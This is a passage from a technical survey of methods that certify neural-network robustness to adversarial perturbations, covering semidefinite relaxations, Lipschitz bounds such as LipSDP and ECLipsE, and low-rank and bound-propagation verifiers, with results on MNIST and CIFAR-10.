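If the r's are signs, either r₁ + r₂ or r₁ − r₂ is zero, and the maximum is 2. Unit vectors allow a larger value. With r₁ and r₂ at an angle of 2θ and r₃ halfway between them, the value is 1 + cos θ + sin θ. This is largest at θ = 45°, so L̂ = 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

A simpler bound multiplies the norms of the layers. If no input coordinate changes by more than δ, the input to a hidden unit changes by at most δ times the ℓ1 norm of its weights, which is 2δ in this network. The output weights have ℓ1 norm 2, so the product of the norms is 4. Raghunathan and colleagues compare their relaxation with a spectral bound, √d·‖W‖₂·‖v‖₂, where d is the number of inputs and ‖W‖₂ is the largest singular value of W. The spectral bound is 2√2 for this network.

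Now let the classifier's score be f(x) − 1. The score is −1 at the origin and reaches zero at (0.5, 0), where the predicted class changes.

| Bound on the gradient | Value | Certified radius at the origin |
|---|---|---|
| Exact constant | 2 | 0.50 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 2.41 | 0.41 |
| Spectral bound | 2.83 | 0.35 |
| Product of layer norms | 4 | 0.25 |

### The largest-eigenvalue form

Training changes the weights at every step, and solving 45 semidefinite programs each time would be far too slow. The dual program avoids this. Let H be the symmetric matrix with E in its upper right block, Eᵀ in its lower left block and zeros elsewhere, and let N be its number of rows. Write λ⁺ for a matrix's largest eigenvalue, or 0 if all its eigenvalues are negative. Then for any N numbers c₁, …, c_N,

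4L ≤ N·λ⁺(H − diag(c)) + Σₖ max(cₖ, 0).

To prove this, join the signs t and r into one vector y, so that yᵀHy = 2tᵀEr. The largest value of yᵀHy is 4L. For every such y,

yᵀHy = yᵀ(H − diag(c))y + Σₖ cₖ,

and y has squared length N, so the first term is at most N·λ⁺(H − diag(c)). The smallest value of the bound over all c is exactly 4L̂.

This is the dual program from the basic problem with the correction for an infeasible point built in, so the numbers cₖ are unconstrained. For the two-unit network, setting them all to zero gives L ≤ 5√6/4, or about 3.06. Choosing c = (2 + √2, √2, √2, √2, 2) leaves H − diag(c) with no positive eigenvalue and lowers the bound to 1 + √2.

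Raghunathan and colleagues add the right-hand side for every pair of classes to the usual classification loss, and train c together with the weights. If q is a unit eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue, the derivative of that eigenvalue with respect to the matrix is qqᵀ. A training step therefore needs only the top eigenvector, which the iterative Lanczos method usually finds quickly. Each step uses one randomly chosen class and its nine pairs, because computing all 45 eigenvectors would take five times as long.

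Some pairs of classes determined the worst-case bound far more often than others. Giving these pairs a larger penalty improved the certificate and reduced the error under PGD. The current c also gives a valid certificate throughout training, and for the finished network this certificate was almost as good as the one from solving the programs exactly.

The penalty has an advantage over training on attacks. The loss under an attack is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so it can fall because the attack has become less effective, even if the worst-case loss does not. An upper bound can be loose too, but a looser bound makes the objective larger, so training favours networks with tighter bounds.

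### Results on MNIST

Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks with 500 hidden units in five ways and evaluated them at δ = 0.1. The network trained with the semidefinite penalty misclassified 4.2% of unperturbed test images. PGD with five random restarts raised its error to 15%, and the certificate proves that no attack can raise it above 35%.

The other four networks had no dual variables from training, so certifying each one required solving all the programs afterwards. This took about 10 minutes per pair of classes and 8 hours per network. The relaxation was always tighter than the spectral bound, but the certified error bound was often too high to be informative. The network trained against PGD was one such case, even though its error under that attack was only 11%.

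Penalising the size of the weights did not help much either. One network was trained with a penalty on the spectral norm and another with a penalty on the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights. PGD alone caused more errors on each of them than any attack can cause on the network with the semidefinite penalty.

At about the same time, Zico Kolter and Eric Wong developed a different certificate based on a separate linear program for each input. They trained a network of the same shape with their own bound, so Raghunathan and colleagues could apply both certificates to both networks.

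| Network trained with | PGD error | Semidefinite bound | Linear-programming bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite penalty | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear-programming bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each certificate is nearly useless on the network trained with the other. The first network's robust error is at most 35%, so the linear-programming bound of 99% is at least 64 percentage points too high. The semidefinite bound for the second network is at least 67 points too high. Training with a certificate evidently produces weights that suit that certificate, and a poor result from a different one is weak evidence about the network's robustness.

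The robust error lies between 15% and 35% for the first network and between 22% and 26% for the second, so the table does not show which is more robust. Kolter and Wong's method had the advantage of working for deeper networks, and it certified a four-layer convolutional network with an error of at most 5.7%.

Raghunathan and colleagues suggest that most of the gap between their network and the best adversarially trained ones comes from the shallow architecture rather than the certificate. They note that PGD training on the same architecture reached an error of 11%, not much better than their own network's PGD error. However, both figures are lower bounds on the robust error, so one cannot infer from them how much accuracy under the strongest attack depends on the architecture.

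### Where the bound loses precision

The method can lose precision by using the largest gradient, allowing activation patterns that no input can produce, and relaxing signs to vectors. Each loss can occur without the other two.

The one-input score 1 − relu(x) equals 1 at x = −1. The answer flips at x = 1, so the true radius is 2. The true constant, the formal constant and the relaxation all equal 1, so the certified radius is only 1. The score is flat between −1 and 0, but the bound is computed as if it fell at its steepest rate all the way. Restricting the maximum to gradients inside the ball doesn't help, because every ball of radius above 1 contains points where the slope is −1.

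An earlier example showed that impossible activation patterns can cause an unlimited loss. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, which depends on the biases, the constants added to the hidden units' inputs. The network has an even number d of units relu(x + bᵢ), half with output weight 1 and half with output weight −1. If all the biases are equal, the units cancel and the score is constant. If the biases are −1 for the positive units and 1 for the negative ones, the score has slope −d/2 between −1 and 1. The formal constant ignores biases, so it is d/2 in both cases. Improving the semidefinite program cannot fix this as long as the program uses only the weights.

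Depth makes this loss easier to produce. Kuang and colleagues also describe the network relu(−1000·relu(1000x)), whose output is always zero because the outer unit never receives a positive input. Its formal constant is a million, the size its slope would have if both units were on.

The two-unit network loses precision only in the relaxation, by a factor of 1.21. Raghunathan and colleagues had presented the relaxation as a heuristic modelled on MAX CUT. Wang and colleagues observed that it is the standard relaxation of an ∞→1 norm, so Grothendieck's inequality applies:

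L ≤ L̂ ≤ K_G·L.

The relaxation therefore certifies at least 56% of the radius that the exact formal constant L would certify. Computing L exactly would certify no more images at δ = 0.1 than the relaxation certifies at δ = 0.056. Any larger shortfall must come from using the largest gradient or from including activation patterns that no input can produce.

### How loose the relaxation is on trained networks

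Wang and colleagues implemented the relaxation in a tool, GeoLIP, and used it to bound the Lipschitz constants of two-layer networks trained on MNIST. The table gives the bounds for one output under ℓ∞ perturbations. The linear program is the degree-2 method of Latorre and colleagues. The last column is the largest gradient norm found at 200,000 random inputs, a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant.

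| Hidden units | Semidefinite relaxation | Linear program | Product of layer norms | Largest sampled gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 142 | 180 | 412 | 135 |
| 16 | 185 | 259 | 579 | 175 |
| 64 | 288 | 510 | 1,208 | 254 |
| 128 | 346 | 780 | 2,004 | 266 |
| 256 | 425 | 1,012 | 2,697 | 307 |

For 8 and 16 units, Wang and colleagues also computed the formal constant exactly by trying every activation pattern. It matched the largest sampled gradient to two decimal places, so the true and formal constants are practically equal for these networks. The relaxation is only 5.5% and 5.7% too high, far less than the worst-case factor of about 1.78 allows.

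For 256 units, the relaxation is 38% above the sampled value. Part of this gap may come from impossible patterns and from gradients that sampling missed, so the relaxation's own loss could be much smaller. All these ratios are below 1.783, which Wang and colleagues present as support for their theorem. This is a weak test because a larger ratio would not have contradicted the theorem, which compares the relaxation with the formal constant, and that constant can be well above the sampled value.

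The relaxation was also faster than the linear program. With 256 units it took 71 seconds per class, compared with about 45 minutes.

### Euclidean perturbations and LipSDP

For Euclidean perturbations, the same approach leads to an ∞→2 norm and the smaller factor √(π/2), about 1.253. In 2019, Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues introduced LipSDP, another semidefinite method for this case. They derived it from control theory, without using matrix norms or Grothendieck's inequality.

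LipSDP compares two inputs that differ by Δx. Let pᵢ = wᵢ·Δx be the change in the input of hidden unit i, and aᵢ the change in its output. The slope of a ReLU is between 0 and 1, so aᵢ lies between 0 and pᵢ, and aᵢ(pᵢ − aᵢ) is never negative. LipSDP looks for multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 and the smallest number ζ such that

ζ‖Δx‖₂² − (v·a)² − 2 Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ(pᵢ − aᵢ) ≥ 0

for all vectors Δx and a. The left side is a quadratic form, so the condition says that a certain matrix is positive semidefinite. Since the sum is never negative for the actual network, the score changes by at most √ζ·‖Δx‖₂.

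For the two-unit network, λ₁ = λ₂ = 2 and ζ = 4 satisfy the condition, because the left side equals

2(p₁ − a₁)² + 2(p₂ − a₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)².

This proves a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 for Euclidean perturbations. The bound is exact, because the gradient (2, 0) has length 2.

Wang and colleagues showed that, for two-layer networks, LipSDP is the dual of the relaxation of the ∞→2 norm. The ratio aᵢ/pᵢ corresponds to the slope sᵢ, so the change in the score is v·a = Δx·(Ms). For a fixed s, the largest possible ratio of the size of this change to ‖Δx‖₂ is ‖Ms‖₂. LipSDP and the matrix norm therefore describe the same maximisation, and LipSDP's bound is at most 25.3% above the formal constant.

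In experiments on five networks with 8 to 256 hidden units, both methods gave the same values to three decimal places. For 8 units, the value was 6.531, while the exact formal constant was 6.527. But with 256 units, LipSDP took 758 seconds and the original relaxation took 4 seconds.

The duality holds for LipSDP-Neuron, the version with one multiplier per hidden unit. Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a more precise version, LipSDP-Network, but Patricia Pauli and colleagues later showed that it can fail to give an upper bound. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per layer, which makes the program smaller and the bound looser.

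A bound for Euclidean perturbations can be converted into one for ℓ∞ perturbations by multiplying its constant by √d, because if no coordinate of z exceeds δ, the Euclidean length of z is at most √d·δ. For MNIST, √d is 28. Wang and colleagues report a Euclidean bound of 18.59 for 256 units, which converts to 521. If both sets of figures describe the same network, this is looser than the 425 from the direct relaxation but tighter than the 1,012 from the linear program, although Wang and colleagues call such conversions too loose to be useful.

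### More layers

With two hidden layers, the formal constant is the maximum of a sum of products of three unknowns (two slopes and a sign from the ℓ1 norm), so it is no longer a matrix norm. LipSDP avoids these products by treating the changes in the hidden units, rather than the slopes, as the unknowns. For each unit in each layer, the inequality a(p − a) ≥ 0 involves only the change in that unit's output and the changes in the previous layer. Weighting each inequality by its multiplier and adding them gives a single quadratic form for any number of layers.

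Wang and colleagues adapted this to ℓ∞ perturbations by requiring (Δxⱼ)² ≤ 1 for each input coordinate and giving each constraint its own multiplier. For one hidden layer, the resulting dual program has the same value as their original relaxation. They then applied it to deeper MNIST networks with 64 units in each hidden layer.

| Layers | Semidefinite bound | Product of layer norms | Largest sampled gradient | Time per class |
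|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 529 | 9,024 | 312 | 121 s |
| 7 | 5,157 | 14 million | 1,169 | 284 s |
| 8 | 8,327 | 82 million | 1,131 | 330 s |

For the eight-layer network, the semidefinite bound is almost 10,000 times smaller than the product of norms, but still 7.4 times the sampled gradient. With three layers, it is only 1.7 times the sampled gradient. The experiment does not show whether the growing gap comes from impossible patterns, the relaxation or incomplete sampling.

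Nobody has proved a network-independent approximation factor for the multi-layer program. The earlier hardness result rules out such a guarantee relative to the true constant unless P = NP. Whether the program approximates the formal constant within a fixed factor remains open.

### Lipschitz bounds in 2025 and 2026

Network size is still the main obstacle for semidefinite bounds. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods on untrained networks with 64 units per hidden layer and a time limit of 60 seconds. An exact mixed-integer method handled 192 hidden units, the semidefinite method LipSDP handled 576, and sampling gradients at 50,000 inputs handled 704.

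Sampling does not give a certificate, because the largest gradient may be at an input that the sample missed. Nazarov and colleagues emphasise that LipSDP's bounds can be very loose, and report a bound at least 356% above their sampled estimate for one network trained to distinguish 1s from 7s. But their estimate is a lower bound and covers a limited region of inputs, while LipSDP's bound covers all inputs. The comparison therefore overstates how loose LipSDP is as a bound on the global constant.

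Accounts of LipSDP's running time differ. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) describes it as exponential in the number of layers. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) gives cubic growth in the number of hidden units for the semidefinite step of a related training method. One would expect polynomial growth from a semidefinite program of this size, but even with cubic growth, a network with ten times as many units takes about a thousand times as long.

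*ECLipsE* (2024) reduces the cost by dividing LipSDP's large matrix condition into a sequence of smaller ones. The method starts with ordinary Euclidean length at the input. At each layer it chooses a positive definite matrix S and measures a change a in the hidden units by the weighted length √(aᵀSa). It chooses S so that this length is never greater than the weighted length at the previous layer. For ReLU networks the update is

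S_new = Λ − ¼ ΛW S_old⁻¹ WᵀΛ,

where Λ is the diagonal matrix of the layer's multipliers. If the last matrix S satisfies S − F·vvᵀ ⪰ 0, meaning that the left side is positive semidefinite, then 1/√F is a Lipschitz bound. For the two-unit network, taking Λ to be the identity gives S = ½I and F = ¼, so the bound is again 2.

The running time grows linearly with the number of layers. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) points out that memory use need not grow with depth, because the method keeps only a fixed number of matrices at a time. The estimates in *ECLipsE* are comparable with those of earlier methods. However, convolutional layers have to be written out as large ordinary layers, and *ECLipsE* leaves residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, for future work.

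Passing a matrix from one layer to the next is essential because, as ul Abdeen and colleagues show, if the layers are treated independently, the best bound for each is its largest singular value. Multiplying these gives the product of norms. To reduce the computation needed for training, they check layer-wise matrix conditions only on randomly chosen low-dimensional subspaces. A matrix condition that holds on a subspace may fail elsewhere, so passing these checks does not by itself certify the network.

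The product of norms is sometimes a better bound than it was for Wang and colleagues' deep networks. Kuang and colleagues trained a three-layer MNIST network with 100 units in each hidden layer and obtained the following Euclidean bounds.

| Method | Lipschitz bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 26.78 | Not reported |
| Product of norms after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 s |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 min 46 s |

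The rescaling multiplies all the weights and the bias entering a ReLU by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number. This changes the layer norms but not the function the network computes, so an optimiser can search for the scaling that gives the smallest product of norms. In this case, rescaling achieved 54% of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time.

Other researchers build a Lipschitz limit into the architecture, so no semidefinite program is needed after training. Kuang and colleagues compared four such designs on MNIST with networks trained using a penalty on the product of norms, at Euclidean limits between 10 and 100. Their own design, which replaces ReLUs with sines and cosines, had the lowest training loss at seven of the ten limits. Test accuracy stayed between 98.05% and 98.79% across all methods and limits, so the differences in training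 loss had little effect on it. Kuang and colleagues did not measure accuracy under attack.

Xu and Sivaranjani reduce the looseness caused by impossible activation patterns by bounding the gradient only within a chosen region. A ReLU that stays on throughout the region has slope 1, and one that stays off has slope 0. Whether a unit stays on or off depends on the biases, which global bounds ignore. Their method works through the layers, updating the range of possible slopes for each unit. As the region shrinks, the bound approaches the norm of the gradient at its centre. Each new region needs its own bound, so one computation no longer covers every input.

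## Certifying one input at a time

A global gradient bound depends on the steepest slope a network could have anywhere. A certificate for one input only has to cover the ball around that input, where many hidden units may stay on or stay off throughout. In November 2018 Raghunathan and colleagues published a relaxation for this task that works for ReLU networks of any depth, but it requires solving a new semidefinite program for every input and every rival class.

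### ReLUs as quadratic constraints

The unknowns are the input coordinates and the outputs of all the hidden units. A hidden unit with input x and output z = relu(x) satisfies

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and z(z − x) = 0.

The equation makes z either 0 or x, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. If x lies between l and u, then (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, or x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. The attacker's objective is the rival's score minus the current class's score, which is linear in the outputs of the last hidden layer. Finding the worst perturbation therefore means maximising a linear function under linear and quadratic constraints, and the formulation so far is exact.

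Let P be the matrix of products of every two entries in a list containing 1 and all the unknowns. All the constraints are linear in P. The relaxation still requires P to be positive semidefinite but no longer requires it to come from a single list of numbers. Each unknown then becomes a vector, a unit vector e stands for 1, and the value of the unknown x is ⟨x, e⟩. As with the program that Awasthi and colleagues use to attack two-layer networks, a negative maximum certifies the input against that rival class.

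### One hidden unit

For a single unit with input range l to u, the constraints on the vectors are

- ⟨z, e⟩ ≥ 0 and ⟨z, e⟩ ≥ ⟨x, e⟩,
- ⟨z, z − x⟩ = 0,
- ‖x‖₂² ≤ (l + u)⟨x, e⟩ − lu.

The second line puts z on a sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to x. The largest possible output is therefore (⟨x, e⟩ + ‖x‖₂)/2. Since relu(x) = (x + |x|)/2, the relaxation in effect replaces |x| with the vector length ‖x‖₂, and the third line limits that length.

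The usual linear program replaces the graph of the ReLU with a triangle bounded by z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). With l = −1, u = 3 and x = 0, the true output is 0, but the linear program allows values up to 0.75 and the semidefinite program up to 0.87. For a single unit, the linear program is never looser than the semidefinite program.

The semidefinite and linear programs can both still improve on a global bound. The score 1 − relu(x) at x = −1 has a true radius of 2, but the gradient bound certified only 1. Within distance δ ≤ 2 of this input, the semidefinite program bounds the relu's output by δ²/4, so it certifies every radius below 2, as does the linear program.

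### Several units together

The semidefinite program has an advantage when units share inputs. For example, the true maximum of relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂) within distance δ of the origin is 2δ. The linear program handles each unit separately. Each unit's input ranges from −2δ to 2δ, so the two upper lines add up to x₁ + 2δ, which gives a bound of 3δ.

In the semidefinite program the total is at most

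⟨x₁, e⟩ + ½(‖x₁ + x₂‖₂ + ‖x₁ − x₂‖₂).

The squares of the last two lengths add up to 2‖x₁‖₂² + 2‖x₂‖₂², which is at most 4δ². The sum of the two lengths is therefore at most 2√2·δ, which gives a bound of (1 + √2)δ, or about 2.41δ.

This gain can grow with the size of the network. Raghunathan and colleagues considered a network with m hidden units, d inputs, random incoming weights of ±1 and output weights of 1, and took radius 1 at the origin. The linear program's value is at least md/2, because even at the origin it allows each unit to output half its maximum of d. The semidefinite program's value is at most the spectral bound √d·‖W‖₂·‖v‖₂, which is of order m√d + d√m with high probability. When m = d, the linear bound is larger by a factor of order √d.

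### The relation to Grothendieck's inequality

The global gradient bound for this two-unit network is also 1 + √2. The two programs agree at the origin for every two-layer network without biases or negative output weights. Each unit then contributes vᵢ(⟨hᵢ, e⟩ + ‖hᵢ‖₂)/2, where hᵢ is the vector for its input. These terms add up to half the relaxation of the ∞→1 norm of the extended matrix [M, M**1**]. By Grothendieck's inequality, the bound is at most K_G times the true maximum.

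This guarantee can fail when an output weight is negative. For example, two identical hidden units can compute relu(x) − relu(x), which is always 0. In the relaxation, x can be a vector of length δ at right angles to e. The first unit's output can then be δ/2 while the second's is 0, so the bound is at least δ/2. If the second unit's incoming weight is changed to 0.99, the true maximum is δ/100 but the bound is still at least δ/2, which is 50 times too high. The ratio grows without limit as that weight approaches 1.

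The per-input program therefore belongs to the same family of relaxations, but it has no constant approximation factor for ReLU networks in general. Grothendieck's inequality applies to maxima over signs that an attacker can choose independently, whereas a network's hidden units all depend on the same input. A better rounding method would not give a constant factor, because the gap is between the relaxation's value and the true maximum.

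### Results on three networks

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the program on three networks at δ = 0.1, using 1,000 random MNIST test images. Two networks had one layer of 500 hidden units, one trained with their gradient penalty and the other with Kolter and Wong's linear-programming bound. The third had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units and was trained on PGD attacks. None had been trained with the new relaxation.

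| Network trained with | PGD error | Per-input semidefinite bound | Linear-programming bound | Global gradient bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
| Linear-programming bound | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| PGD attacks | 9% | 18% | 100% | Not applicable |

For the first network, the range of possible robust errors shrinks from 15–35% to 15–20%. The semidefinite program also gives the lowest bound on the second network, which was trained to suit the linear program. The linear program is exact when no hidden unit switches within the ball. On a typical image, about 20% of the second network's units could switch, compared with 75% of the first's, which helps explain the bound of 97%.

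The third network has the largest remaining gap. On its uncertified images, the correct class led by an average of 1.2 after a PGD attack, compared with 4.5 on the certified ones. Some of the uncertified images may therefore be vulnerable to a stronger attack.

In deeper networks, the outputs of one hidden layer are the inputs of the next, so they need their own ranges l and u to keep their vectors short. Raghunathan and colleagues computed these ranges with interval arithmetic, which treats the units of the previous layer as if they varied independently. Without the ranges for hidden layers, the program left more than 90% of images uncertified.

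The semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, and the linear program took about 5. At that speed, the semidefinite program would need almost six months to process the 10,000 MNIST test images.

### When the relaxation is exact

The relaxation has no constant-factor guarantee, but it is sometimes exact. Richard Zhang's *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* gives a geometric condition for exactness when an attacker seeks the smallest Euclidean change to the input that brings the hidden layer's output within Euclidean distance ρ of a target.

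With one hidden unit, let x̂ be the original input and ẑ > ρ the target output. The relaxation looks for the vector x closest to x̂e for which some permitted output z lies within ρ of ẑe. Because z must lie in the ball with diameter from the origin to x, such a z exists when

‖x − 2ẑe‖₂ − ‖x‖₂ ≤ 2ρ

There is also an upper limit on ⟨x, e⟩, but it does not matter for small x̂. The boundary is a hyperbola because it consists of points whose distances to two fixed points differ by a constant. Its tip, (ẑ − ρ)e, corresponds to the attacker's true best input.

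The relaxation is exact if the tip is the closest point of the hyperbola to x̂e. Since x̂e is on the inner side of the curve, its distance to the tip must be less than the curve's radius of curvature there, (ẑ² − ρ²)/ρ. In the earlier example with x̂ = −1 and ẑ = 1, the distance is 2 − ρ and the radius of curvature is (1 − ρ²)/ρ, so the relaxation is exact for ρ below ½. For ρ between ½ and 1, points on the sides of the hyperbola are closer to x̂e than the tip is, and the relaxation returns a vector that corresponds to no real input.

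For a whole hidden layer with weight matrix W, Zhang proves a sufficient condition. Let ẑ_min be the smallest target output and κ = ‖W‖₂²·‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞, which is 1 when the rows of W are at right angles and have length 1. The relaxation is exact if

ρ < ẑ_min / (2(1 + κ))

and every unit's original input differs from its target by less than ẑ_min²/(2ρκ). It is also exact in the trivial case where the original output is already within ρ of the target.

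These results do not prove that the MNIST certificates are exact. They concern Euclidean perturbations and a target of limited size, while misclassification only requires the output to cross a plane. One can treat the far side of a plane as a ball of infinite radius, but the theorem applies only when ρ is small.

A second layer can make the relaxation loose even when it leaves the network's output unchanged. The function relu(relu(x)) equals relu(x), but its relaxation has a separate vector for each layer. The hyperbola now restricts the first layer's output z. If x̂ is negative, the size of the perturbation is ‖z‖₂ + |x̂|cos θ, where θ is the angle between z and e. Turning z away from e reduces the second term, and along the hyperbola the first term may grow too little to compensate. The relaxation then gives a smaller perturbation than any real attack needs.

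Zhang found the same pattern in his experiments. On a convolutional network, he reports finding exact solutions 100% of the time for the first layer alone and 0% of the time for two or more layers. An inexact relaxation can still certify an input, as the 18% bound on the PGD-trained network shows, but it no longer identifies the best attack.

### Low-rank solvers

For n input coordinates and hidden units in total, the matrix P has about n² entries, and a general-purpose solver's worst-case running time grows like n⁶. For an MNIST network with 200 hidden units, P has about a million entries. In *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, Chiu and Zhang (2023) limit each vector to r coordinates, which leaves about nr numbers to find. Setting r = 1 gives the original problem, and r = n + 1 gives the full relaxation.

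The smaller problem is not convex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum, whose value would not be a valid certificate. Chiu and Zhang instead compute a bound from the dual variables that the solver reports, correcting it if the dual matrix has a negative eigenvalue. This bound is valid even if the solver stops too early. If an eigenvalue is clearly negative, its eigenvector shows how to improve the solution by giving every vector one more coordinate. The algorithm then increases r and repeats.

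In the experiments, r never had to exceed 10, although a guarantee for every problem can require r of order √n. The theory also assumes that the solver avoids points where a hidden unit's input is exactly zero.

They compared two versions of the method, with and without ranges for the hidden units, against the best possible linear relaxation of each ReLU. They also included α,β-CROWN, which won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition in 2021 and 2022. It combines fast linear bounds with branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases where a chosen hidden unit is on or off. It would settle every input given unlimited time, but they limited it to 300 seconds.

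The table shows how many of 1,000 correctly classified images were certified, and the average time per image. The network had two hidden layers of 100 units and was trained on PGD attacks. The low-rank column is for the version with ranges.

| Perturbation | Not broken by PGD | Low-rank semidefinite | α,β-CROWN | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, radius 1.0 | 774 | 762 (47 s) | 672 (24 s) | 209 (8 s) |
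| ℓ2, radius 1.5 | 471 | 411 (56 s) | 248 (138 s) | 11 (11 s) |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.10 | 831 | 791 (87 s) | 791 (2 s) | 314 (16 s) |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.15 | 626 | 484 (127 s) | 535 (22 s) | 11 (15 s) |

Under Euclidean perturbations of radius 1.0, the semidefinite method leaves only 12 images undecided. Under ℓ∞ perturbations, α,β-CROWN certifies at least as many images in much less time, but this result depends on how the network was trained. On a network trained without any defence, the low-rank method certified 267 images at ℓ∞ radius 0.05, compared with 238 for α,β-CROWN, but took 229 seconds per image, compared with 43 for α,β-CROWN.

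### Interior-point vanishing

Standard semidefinite solvers can also fail for numerical reasons. An interior-point solver works with matrices whose eigenvalues are all strictly positive. The Grothendieck relaxation always allows such a matrix, since the identity satisfies its constraints. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) found in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* that the per-input program for a deep network often has no such matrix. The program and its dual may then have different optimal values, and the solver cannot confirm that it has finished.

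A single hidden unit can cause this. If a unit is off throughout the ball and its upper limit u is 0, the range constraint forces its vector to have length zero. P then has a zero on its diagonal, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero. Fast methods can find and remove some of these units beforehand, but finding all of them is about as hard as the original verification problem. A unit with very small incoming weights also pushes the smallest eigenvalue towards zero.

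Ueda and colleagues tried 50 problems at each depth, using MNIST networks with 20 units per layer. The table shows how many problems the solver finished.

| Layers | Original program | Without ranges for hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 100% |
| 10 | 14% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 66% |

Dropping the ranges worked best of their five remedies, and they conclude that the ranges do more harm than good. This conflicts with the earlier finding that certificates were nearly useless without the ranges. Chiu and Zhang also found that, without ranges, their method became looser than the linear program on a network with nine hidden layers.

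The evidence for dropping the ranges is weaker than it appears from the table. Ueda and colleagues measured the loss of tightness only on problems that every method could solve, which excludes nearly all the deeper networks. They also compared the programs' optimal values rather than the number of certified images. A solver may well finish the simpler program and return a bound that certifies nothing. Another option is to compute a corrected bound from the dual variables, as Chiu and Zhang do, because that bound is valid whether or not the solver has converged.

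### Semidefinite bounds inside fast verifiers

Bound propagation avoids solving large optimisation programs. It bounds each ReLU above and below by linear functions, then works backwards through the layers to get a linear function of the input that is at most the current class's lead everywhere in the ball. Minimising that function over the ball is as easy as attacking a linear classifier.

The standard linear bounds suit ℓ∞ perturbations because they assume a separate range for each coordinate. For a Euclidean ball, the verifier has to compute them over a surrounding box, whose corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

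Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, correct for this. Take the function −relu(x₁) − relu(x₂) on the disc of radius 1. It equals

−½(x₁ + x₂) − ½(|x₁| + |x₂|).

Standard bound propagation uses |x₁| ≤ 1 and |x₂| ≤ 1, which gives a lower bound of −1 for the second part. On the disc, |x₁| + |x₂| is at most √2, so the second part is at least −0.707. This raises the lower bound for the whole function from −1.707 to −1.414, the function's true minimum.

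For a layer of n units with output weights c, input centre x̂ and radius ρ, they show that cᵀrelu(x) ≥ gᵀx + h for every slope vector g, where

h = −½(λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖₂²) + ‖φ‖₂²/λ) and φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ, gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ, 0).

The formula comes from the dual of a small semidefinite program and holds for every λ > 0, so the verifier tunes one extra number per layer and never runs a semidefinite solver. When x̂ = 0, the constant can be up to √n times smaller in size than the standard one.

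Chiu and colleagues tested the method on 200 images per network. The table gives the share of images that were correctly classified and certified under Euclidean perturbations. The largest network has about 65,000 hidden units and 2.47 million weights. "Other bound propagation" is the best of four verifiers. These include β-CROWN, which uses branch and bound, and two extensions that add constraints.

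| Network and radius | Limit from PGD | SDP-CROWN | Other bound propagation | Product of layer norms | Low-rank semidefinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 1.0 | 54% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 41% (173 s) | 29% | 53% (0.3 h) |
| MNIST, small convolutional, 0.3 | 84.5% | 81.5% (12 s) | 19.5% (248 s) | 77.5% | Too slow |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional, 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 6% (282 s) | 47.5% | Too slow |

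On the large network, SDP-CROWN certifies ten times as many images as the other bound-propagation methods. But the product of layer norms also easily beats those methods, and computing it takes about a second for the whole network. Chiu and colleagues had retrained all the networks to keep this product small, so the results may not carry over to ordinary networks. On the fully connected network, SDP-CROWN is far less accurate than the full semidefinite method, and slower bound-propagation methods also do better.

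### Choosing a method

All these certificates are valid, so one is enough to prove an input robust. An attack should come first, since an input that PGD can break cannot be certified. The methods that need the least compute can then certify the easy inputs, leaving the more demanding methods for the rest.

A global gradient bound is the natural choice for certifying many inputs quickly when training has kept the bound small. If the network was trained differently, the bound may be useless, as the 93% error bound above shows. A few test images are enough to check whether it is.

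For ℓ∞ perturbations of other networks, bound propagation with branch and bound is the best starting point. Many highly ranked entries in the verification competition use bound propagation, and in Chiu and Zhang's tests it was much faster than the semidefinite program at similar accuracy. On networks with a few hundred hidden units, a per-input semidefinite program is worth the extra time for inputs that the faster method leaves undecided.

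For Euclidean perturbations, the low-rank program is the most accurate option on small networks, and SDP-CROWN is better on networks with thousands of units. Anyone using an interior-point solver on a network with ten or more layers should check that the solver has converged and take the certificate from the dual variables rather than from the value the solver reports.

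## Learning a classifier that resists perturbations

A learner must use labelled examples to choose a classifier that is correct on new inputs and stays correct when those inputs are slightly perturbed. For degree-2 threshold classifiers, Awasthi and colleagues give a polynomial-time learner with a provable guarantee. The learner attacks one candidate classifier after another and learns from each successful attack.

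### γ-approximate robust learning

An algorithm γ-approximately robustly learns a class of classifiers if it returns a classifier in the class with robust error at most ε at radius δ/γ whenever the examples come from a distribution on which some classifier in the class has robust error zero at radius δ. It must do this for every δ and ε, in polynomial time and from polynomially many examples, but it may fail with a small probability.

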